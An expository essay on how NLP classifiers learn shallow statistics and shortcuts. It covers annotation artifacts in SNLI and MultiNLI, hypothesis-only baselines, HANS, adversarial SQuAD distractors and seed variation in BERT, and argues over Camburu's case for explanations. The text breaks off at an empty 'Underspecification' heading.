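# Shallow statistics in neural language models and the case for explanations

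## How language classifiers are trained and tested

The data used to train and test neural language models often contain surface patterns that go together with the correct answer, such as a single word, the length of a sentence, or the number of words that two sentences share. Researchers call these patterns shallow input statistics, and a model that relies on them can score well without doing the task. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) argued in *e-SNLI* that models trained simply for high test accuracy often come to depend on such patterns and break easily as a result. They proposed that models should learn from human explanations as well as from right answers, and collected a large dataset of explanations. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) added that the public will not trust neural networks, and has no good grounds to, without intelligible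 reasons for their decisions.

### Training and held-out accuracy

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines classification as "assigning a category to an input". Examples include sorting mail and deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A programmer could write the rules by hand, but rules for language take a long time to write and are hard to maintain. Most classifiers therefore learn from labeled examples, which are texts paired with the correct category.

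A neural classifier is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It turns the words of a text into numbers, combines these through several layers, and ends with a probability for each possible label. For film reviews, let *y* be 1 if the review is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let *ŷ* be the probability that the classifier gives to "positive". Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

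loss = −[*y* ln *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *ŷ*)]

For a positive review only the first term counts. A classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 then incurs a loss of 0.105; at 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.1 it is 2.303, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training looks for the parameters that make the average of this loss over all *N* training examples as small as possible:

minimize (1/*N*) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *N*)

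The lecture slides *Text Classification* (2026) call this average the empirical risk, and the whole procedure is called empirical risk minimization. In practice, a computer starts from random parameters, takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves it slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch. Only texts and labels enter the average. Two sets of parameters that give the same probabilities on the training examples have the same empirical risk, no matter how differently they would behave on other texts.

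A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorize them. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), one classifier that used individual words and word pairs as evidence got 99.7% of its training examples right but only 78.2% of new ones. Researchers therefore keep some labeled examples from the same source out of training and report held-out accuracy, the share of these examples that the classifier gets right.

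There is a good statistical reason to take training and test examples from the same source. If both are random draws from one population, accuracy on the test examples is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further draws from that population. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy near 78%, the sampling error will usually be below one percentage point. Neither property is guaranteed for a different population, such as reviews from another website or decade.

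### Natural language inference

Much of the debate over shallow statistics has concerned a single task, natural language inference (NLI). A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise because the same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

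Entailment here is looser than in logic. It covers any conclusion that an ordinary reader would draw using ordinary knowledge of the world. The labels also depend on whether the two sentences are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences report the same event and neutral if they may report different ones. The researchers resolved this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one scene.

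NLI appealed to researchers as a test of language understanding because, in principle, the only hard part is working out what the sentences mean. The classifier only has to pick one of three labels, whereas a translation system must also produce fluent text in another language.

Neural networks need a great deal of data, and no large collection of human-written pairs existed before Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave the two dogs and their three hypotheses as an example to follow. Workers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a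 label that was already fixed, rather than labeling existing pairs of sentences.

The result was 570,152 pairs, with the three labels in nearly equal numbers, so a classifier that always gives the most common answer is right about a third of the time. The hypotheses averaged 8.3 words and the premises 14.1. The researchers asked four other workers to label each of about a tenth of the pairs, and kept a label if at least three of the five people, including the original writer, agreed on it. At least three agreed on 98% of the checked pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. The 10,000 test pairs all come from this checked portion, and no caption appears in both the training and the test data.

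Photo captions describe visible scenes, which leaves out most of what people write and talk about. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore used nearly the same method with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) has about 433,000 pairs. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Other workers relabeled the test pairs.

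Unlike SNLI, MultiNLI has only five of its ten genres in its training data, with "matched" test examples from those five and "mismatched" ones from the other five. ESIM, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 72.3% on the matched examples and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The change of genre affects the premises much more than the hypotheses. Workers from the same pool wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, under closely similar instructions, so any writing habits they had would appear in both test sets. The similar scores therefore don't prove that the model had learned something general. Changing the training corpus made a far larger difference. ESIM scored 86.7% on the SNLI test set after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. Those two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of the gap is due to the subject matter and how much to the writers.

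The relabeling in both projects checked only whether each label fitted its pair. Someone who has to invent many false statements may settle on a quick method, such as adding "not", and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, later found traces of such methods in both corpora. They point out that these methods don't make any single example wrong. The problem is the similarity among hypotheses written for the same label, which checking one pair at a time cannot reveal.

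### The exclamation mark

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, by the computer scientist He He (2022), gives a toy example of a few film reviews in which every positive review ends in an exclamation mark and no negative one does. Two rules fit these reviews equally well: a review is positive if it recommends the film, or a review is positive if it ends in an exclamation mark. The rules give different answers only when a review breaks the pattern, as in "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

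Suppose the training and test data each contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and in both, 95% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones end in "!". In a test set of 1,000 reviews, the rule "! means positive, anything else means negative" correctly classifies 475 of the 500 positive reviews and 475 of the 500 negative ones. Its held-out accuracy is 95%, even though it uses none of the words in the reviews.

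Training favours this rule because it greatly reduces the loss. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If it uses only the exclamation mark, its best policy is to output 0.95 when the mark is present and 0.05 when it is absent, which lowers the average loss to 0.199. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the one review in twenty that breaks the pattern. These exceptions are the main thing in the data that could still move the classifier towards using the content of the reviews.

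The link between "!" and praise is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but is not part of the task and may fail elsewhere. It is also an artifact if it comes from the way the dataset was made, for example if the compiler took the positive reviews from a fan forum whose members use many exclamation marks and the negative ones from a newspaper. If filmgoers everywhere punctuated their reviews this way, the correlation would still be spurious, but it would not be an artifact. (Usage varies, and Camburu's thesis treats the two terms as synonyms.) A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that relies on a spurious correlation, here "'!' means positive". Not every model trained on a dataset with a spurious correlation learns the corresponding shortcut.

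On a website where the same share *q* of positive and negative reviews end in "!", the rule classifies *q* of the positive reviews and 1 − *q* of the negative ones correctly. Since the classes are the same size, its accuracy falls from 95% to ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, whatever the value of *q*. Its average loss rises to 1.52 because half of its confident answers are now wrong. That is more than double the loss of a classifier that always gives each class a probability of ½.

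A model that behaves like this is brittle, meaning that it is accurate on held-out data but prone to fail once a spurious correlation no longer holds. A model is also called brittle if it fails when a single input changes slightly in a way that should not matter. For example, adding an exclamation mark to a damning review will make a classifier that relies on the shortcut change its label to "positive", even though the reviewer's opinion has not changed.

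To test whether a model has taken a particular shortcut, researchers build a challenge set of test examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the exclamation mark shortcut, the set would contain negative reviews that end in "!" and positive reviews that do not. A classifier that uses only the shortcut would score 0% on this set, while one that uses the recommendation would do as well as before. Researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can choose examples to test for it.

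A classifier should learn to ignore the exclamation mark, since it can classify the reviews correctly without it. Many of the features that cause trouble in practice can't simply be ignored. He He compares two pairs with the premise "I love dogs". The hypothesis "I don't love dogs" contradicts it, and "I don't love cats" is neutral. The negation matters to the label in the first pair, but its presence alone doesn't determine the answer, so a model has to learn what else to look at.

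### Explanations

Explanations appeal partly because they could let a person notice at once that a classifier had based its answer on an exclamation mark. Two forms matter most for language. An extractive rationale is a set of words from the input marked as the basis for the answer. Camburu's example is a model that gives "The movie was very good" four stars out of five, with the words "very" and "good" as the rationale. A free-text explanation justifies the answer in ordinary sentences and may draw on knowledge that the input does not contain. To explain why "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park", one can write that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being there. More recent work, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), calls the two forms highlight explanations and natural language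 explanations.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. If a classifier relied on the exclamation mark in a review, but the explanation for its output cited the reviewer's praise for the acting, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

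## The argument that test accuracy rewards shallow statistics

A classifier that had learned nothing but the exclamation mark would still score 95%, and its score would look no different from that of a classifier that used the content of the reviews. Camburu's argument is that many real models are in a similar position. She states it briefly in the introduction to *e-SNLI*, written with three colleagues, and at more length in the first chapter of her thesis. Taken together, the two texts contain five steps:

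1. Test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a spurious correlation in the training data usually holds in the test data too.
2. A model trained only for accuracy will often learn to use such correlations, because they help it to predict the labels.
3. A high score therefore can't show whether the model does the task or relies on a shortcut.
4. A model that relies on a shortcut will fail where the correlation breaks.
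5. People who must act on the model's answers have no good grounds to trust it, however high its score, unless they can find out how it reaches those answers.

The rest of the argument depends on training and test data sharing the same correlations, which Camburu mentions only in passing. Her thesis gives two more reasons for mistrust. Models can pick up racist or sexist patterns from data, and small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make an accurate model give a wrong answer. Camburu and colleagues attribute this second weakness to reliance on shallow statistics, while the thesis lists it separately. Separating them seems safer, because an image classifier that fails after an invisible change to a few pixels may not have learned any shortcut that a person would recognise.

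### Header words

The example in *e-SNLI* is a classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It sorted online discussion group messages from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection, into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got 94.0% of the held-out messages right. It was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier than today's neural networks, and used only which words a message contained.

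To find out which words mattered, the researchers used LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME takes one message, makes many copies with random words deleted, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then looks for a simple formula *g*, in which each of a few words adds or subtracts a fixed amount, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

sum over all copies of: (closeness of the copy to the original) × (classifier's output − output of *g*)²

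The explanation consists of the words in *g* and their weights. For one message, the words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that used this word alone would be right about 72% of the time, so the classifier must have combined it with other clues. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

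The test data had the same quirk as the training data. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports a version of the experiment in which another type of classifier scored 92.4%. "Posting" occurred in 21.6% of the training messages and almost 20% of the test messages, and only two of the messages containing it in each set belonged to the Christian class. A classifier could therefore score better on the test by using the word.

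To test classification outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and his co-authors collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. They also trained a second classifier after removing by hand many of the words they did not expect to be useful elsewhere.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Messages with suspect words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

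Choosing between the classifiers by held-out accuracy would have favored the one that did worse on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the suspect words raised accuracy there by 11.7 percentage points, so reliance on those words must have caused part of the original failure. But the second classifier also lost almost 20 points when it moved from messages to web pages. It may have used clues that the cleaning missed, and web pages differ from newsgroup messages in many other ways. Camburu and colleagues describe the LIME explanations fairly when they write that the classifier separates the classes by header words, but those words may not account for the whole drop.

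### Asthma and pneumonia

Camburu's thesis uses a medical example. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

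Another system in the project learned explicit rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home people who urgently needed admission.

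Camburu presents this as a case of neural networks whose high accuracy hid a dangerous correlation. However, the researchers saw the asthma rule only in the rule-based system and in logistic regression, and concluded that the neural networks must have learned it too. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that they could display as graphs. It also treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. A summary of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports only a belief that the old network had learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. That belief is reasonable because using these patterns would have lowered the training loss, but it remains an inference.

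The pneumonia case also differs from the header words in its cause. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) attributes the bad rule to training outcomes that did not represent medical risk. The labels recorded who died after receiving hospital care, whereas the decision to admit depends on who would die without it. Testing the model at another hospital might not have exposed the problem, because doctors there probably also gave asthmatic patients extra care. The correlation would no longer have held once doctors began using the model to decide whom to admit.

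The researchers knew several ways to deal with asthma, such as leaving that feature out of the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have rated them as low-risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them find and change the weight for asthma.

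### What the hypothesis gives away

NLI makes it easier to measure how common the problem is, because each label describes the relation between two sentences. A classifier that is given only one of them cannot work out that relation, so it should do little better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypothesis without the premise, using fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched examples and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, where the most common label scores about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

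To find the clues, the researchers measured how strongly each word was associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word, and the PMI would be 0. If the true share is 0.9%, that is 2.7 times the expected share, and the PMI is about 1 with natural logarithms. The researchers also added 100 to every count of a word with a label, so that rare words would not dominate the results. After this change, a word that occurs only in contradictions has almost equal counts for the three labels if it occurs three times (103, 100 and 100), but it keeps its strong association if it occurs 3,000 times (3,100, 100 and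 100).

The words with the highest scores suggest how the workers did their task. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, presumably because workers replaced "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general. "Tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" were associated with neutral pairs, since they add plausible details that the premise does not settle. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many photographs showed dogs. The two-dog example in the SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since it used "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and a purpose, "to catch a stick", for the neutral pair.

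Even the most revealing words were not very frequent, so the 67% must come from many different habits. Length was another clue in SNLI. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, in any order, compared with 0.2% of the others. An ordinary NLI model can use this overlap, though a hypothesis-only model can't. Researchers later built the HANS challenge set to test for shortcuts of this kind.

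In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets with a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave every example the most common label. Those four were the smallest datasets, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer each, so the network may have had too little data to learn the clues. Gururangan and colleagues note that earlier research had found that negation and word overlap predicted the labels in SICK, one of the four. So a dataset may contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing the most common label.

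A high hypothesis-only score does not prove that it has them, either. One dataset, SPR, contained hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can tell without reading a premise that the first is likely to be true and the second false. On this dataset the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6% for models that used both sentences. At least part of its success came from knowledge about the world. In another dataset, FN+, the clue had much less to do with meaning. Its makers had replaced words automatically, often producing bad grammar in hypotheses that did not follow from the premise. Poliak and colleagues found that 44 of 50 hypotheses the network had correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 10 of 50 it had correctly labeled as not entailed.

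The words that give away the label in SNLI seem to reflect writing habits more than useful knowledge. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, even though nothing about sleep makes a statement false in general.

### Easy and Hard examples

The 67% figure measures how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, not how much a model that sees both sentences relies on clues in the hypotheses. To investigate this reliance, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only model had classified correctly, and "Hard" examples, which it had got wrong. They then retrained three of the best NLI models of the time (DAM, ESIM and DIIN) on the full training data and tested them on each part.

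| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that NLI models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis, and that most of their success comes from the Easy examples. The second claim is less damaging than it sounds, because a model equally good at Easy and Hard examples would also get most of its correct answers from the Easy ones. Easy examples make up 67% of the SNLI test set and about 72% of DIIN's correct answers. The 20.7-percentage-point gap between DIIN's accuracy on Easy and Hard examples is better evidence.

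A model that copied every answer of the hypothesis-only model would score 100% on the Easy examples and 0% on the Hard ones. DIIN's 72.7% on the Hard examples is very far from that, so it must have relied on something else as well. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much it may have copied. Suppose that DIIN gives the hypothesis-only answer on a share *c* of the examples, and otherwise gives the right answer with probability *a*, regardless of whether the example is Easy or Hard. Then:

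accuracy on Easy examples = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

accuracy on Hard examples = (1 − *c*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *c* = 20.7%, which makes *a* about 92%. On this simple model, DIIN would follow the clues in the hypothesis about a fifth of the time.

This could be too high. Some Hard examples may be difficult for everyone, or have labels that people dispute, and Gururangan and colleagues did not measure how well people do on each part. But it could also be too low as a measure of reliance on artifacts in general. Hard examples may still contain clues that fastText missed or could not use, such as word overlap between the sentences, and DIIN may owe some of its 72.7% to those. (For a related reason, removing the Easy examples from the training data is not a simple remedy, since it can create new artifacts.)

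*e-SNLI* cites the hypothesis-only result as a reason to doubt whether models trained on SNLI learn to understand language or mostly rely on artifacts. The Easy and Hard scores support the narrower conclusion that these models used artifacts enough to raise their overall scores and to make more mistakes where the artifacts were misleading, but did not depend on the hypothesis alone. Their overall scores already suggested that they used more than the hypothesis, since 86.5% is well above the 67.0% that the hypothesis-only model reached. Held-out accuracy is more informative when we also know how accurate a model could be using only a known shortcut.

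### When trust is warranted

Whether a brittle model deserves trust depends on what people want to use it for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, a stated or unstated expectation about what the model will do. A person trusts a model if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. Trust is warranted only if it results from the model's trustworthiness.

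Researchers could, in principle, test whether trust in a model is warranted by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. If someone trusts a model because it has an attractive interface, damaging its predictions while keeping the interface would not change their trust, so that trust is unwarranted, even if the model is very good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

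The held-out test was good evidence that the classifier of religious messages could be trusted to sort more messages from the same newsgroups with about 94% accuracy, but the classifier could not distinguish Christian from atheist writing in general. Camburu's conclusion that such models should not be trusted is right if people expect them to work beyond the source of their training data, as people usually do.

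Her further claim that public trust requires explanations is harder to defend. Jacovi and his co-authors describe two ways for people to gain warranted trust. One of them, extrinsic trust, comes from a model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires a test whose examples resemble the cases on which people will use the model, and which a model can pass only if it can keep the contract. An ordinary held-out test often fails these conditions, but that doesn't show that all tests are inadequate, because researchers can design tests for particular contracts or check a model's record after people start to use it. Still, a test designed for a particular shortcut does not protect against one that nobody has thought of, which was the worry about the pneumonia networks.

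Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning fit what they already regard as a sensible way to do the task. For instance, a user who thinks the number of commas in a text should not affect the answer can trust a model more after learning that it ignores commas. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would give them only unwarranted trust. Good explanations should also make people trust bad models less. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it after seeing some of its predictions, including two mistakes. After they also saw which parts of the images it had used, only 3 did. The experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so the explanations may have made the students more suspicious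 in general. The newsgroup experiments are better evidence, because people recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers and usually picked the one that did better on web pages.

NLI is a poor setting for studying trust. Jacovi and colleagues class it among the tasks in which a wrong answer has no bad consequences for the user, and without risk there is no trust to measure. The Easy and Hard scores bear only on whether the models are trustworthy. The pneumonia project involved real risk, but the researchers had no direct evidence of what the networks had learned. They would have rejected even a network with no harmful patterns, because they could not tell it apart from a dangerous one. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the researchers lacked trust in the networks, which is different from distrusting them because of a known fault.

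## What a test score leaves open about the rule a model learned

Held-out accuracy alone doesn't show what rule a language model learned. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers couldn't tell what their networks had learned. Comparing accuracy on Easy and Hard examples helps a little, but it detects only clues in the hypothesis. Finding shortcuts that involve both sentences requires a challenge set.

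### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such shortcuts in NLI. They suspected that models decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis by checking how well the words match, and they described three rules of this kind:

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Pair where the rule works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
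| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." / "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

A complete clause is also an unbroken stretch of words, and an unbroken stretch uses only words from the premise, so each rule is a special case of the one above it.

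All three rules work well on MultiNLI. Among the training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled "entailment" and 261 are not, so always answering "entailment" for them would be right 89% of the time. The subsequence rule has 1,274 examples in its favor and 72 against, and the constituent rule 1,004 and 58, so each is right about 95% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the rule and still get these right by adding a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction.

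McCoy and colleagues called their challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then made 1,000 examples from each template by varying the words. Half of the resulting 30,000 examples are entailments. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, like "The book read the student." When an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction needed.

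HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment. A model that picked one of its three labels at random would therefore get about two thirds of the non-entailment examples right, whereas a model that followed the rules would get none right.

The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. Two of them, DAM and ESIM, also appeared in the Easy and Hard comparison. The third, SPINN, reads each sentence with a diagram of its grammar. The fourth is BERT, which its developers first trained on a very large amount of text, partly by having it fill in missing words. This first stage is called pretraining, and the later training on a particular task, here MultiNLI, is called fine-tuning.

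| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailment (range over three groups) | Non-entailment, lexical overlap | Non-entailment, subsequence | Non-entailment, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance are better evidence of a shortcut than scores that are merely poor. A model that processed the sentences unreliably would make mistakes in both directions, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT correctly classified 39% of one kind of pair containing "and" (such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor"), but none of the pairs that only swapped subject and object.

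DAM was bound to fail on swapped pairs because it ignores word order. BERT takes word order into account, and other researchers had found that it could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the same templates to the training data, BERT got practically all of HANS right. So BERT could represent the distinction, but training on MultiNLI had not been enough to make BERT use it.

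Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Even after the researchers excluded more than half of the Mechanical Turk workers for failing simple control questions, the rest labeled 76% of a sample correctly, while three linguists got 97%. But the remaining workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they don't seem to have relied on the same rules as the models.

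Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so HANS alone can't show whether a model answers "entailment" because of this overlap or because of something else about such short, artificial sentences. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited ordinary MultiNLI pairs to remove several kinds of overlap while trying to keep the labels correct. BERT then gave "entailment" a lower probability, which is evidence that overlap matters.

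They also repeated the original test, training ordinary BERT on MultiNLI three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). On average it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI. On the non-entailment examples in HANS, it got 9.5% right for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. It was almost always right on the entailment half of HANS and almost always wrong on the non-entailment half, so its overall score was 52.4%, about what guessing would give. The lexical overlap score varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points.

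### Distracting sentences

A similar weakness had already appeared in question answering. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one.

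Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program drafted the sentence. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", picked the false answer "Central Park", and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentences that conflicted with the right answer. If several versions remained, the researchers used the one that led the model to its worst answer.

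Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each question was scored on the worst of several versions. This procedure exaggerates the drop, since anyone who answers a question several times will sometimes slip. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under it. A fairer comparison adds one randomly chosen sentence without consulting the model. Human scores then fell only to 89.2, while the models' average fell to 46.6.

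The models and people also made different kinds of mistakes. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models seem to have picked passages that shared words with the question and contained the right type of answer. In line with this, the added sentence misled one of them less often when four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph.

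The researchers then retrained a model called BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the distracting test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They also made a new version with different false answers and the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned two shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and avoiding the usual false answers. A good score on a challenge set is therefore weak evidence if the model has trained on examples made in the same way.

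### One hundred training runs

A result from a single trained model may be partly luck. To measure how much luck matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label. They tested the models on a part of the corpus they had kept out of training, because the labels of the official MultiNLI test set are not public.

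| Test examples | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailment, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS non-entailment, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS non-entailment, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MultiNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. Yet one run got none of the swapped pairs right, and another got two thirds of them right.

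The scores on MultiNLI could be so similar because very few examples contradict the lexical overlap rule. Only 261 of the 392,702 training examples do, or about 0.07%. If the share is the same in the held-out set, about six or seven of its 9,815 examples contradict the rule. A model that got them all right would score less than 0.1 percentage points higher than one that got them all wrong, other things being equal. Choosing among the 100 runs by held-out accuracy would therefore in effect be choosing at random with respect to this rule.

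No run did well on passive sentences or the subsequence examples, and even the best run got barely half of the lexical overlap group right. The seed affected how strongly a model relied on word overlap for certain constructions, but none of the 100 models learned a rule that covered all of HANS. Because results vary between seeds, comparing two training methods on HANS with one run of each can easily be misleading.

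The better and worse runs appear to differ in more than their scores. Each possible setting of a network's parameters can be pictured as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss, with training moving downhill until it settles in a valley. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap lie in a different valley from those that failed badly. The valleys are about equally deep, so minimizing the loss does not favor one over the other.

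### Underspecification

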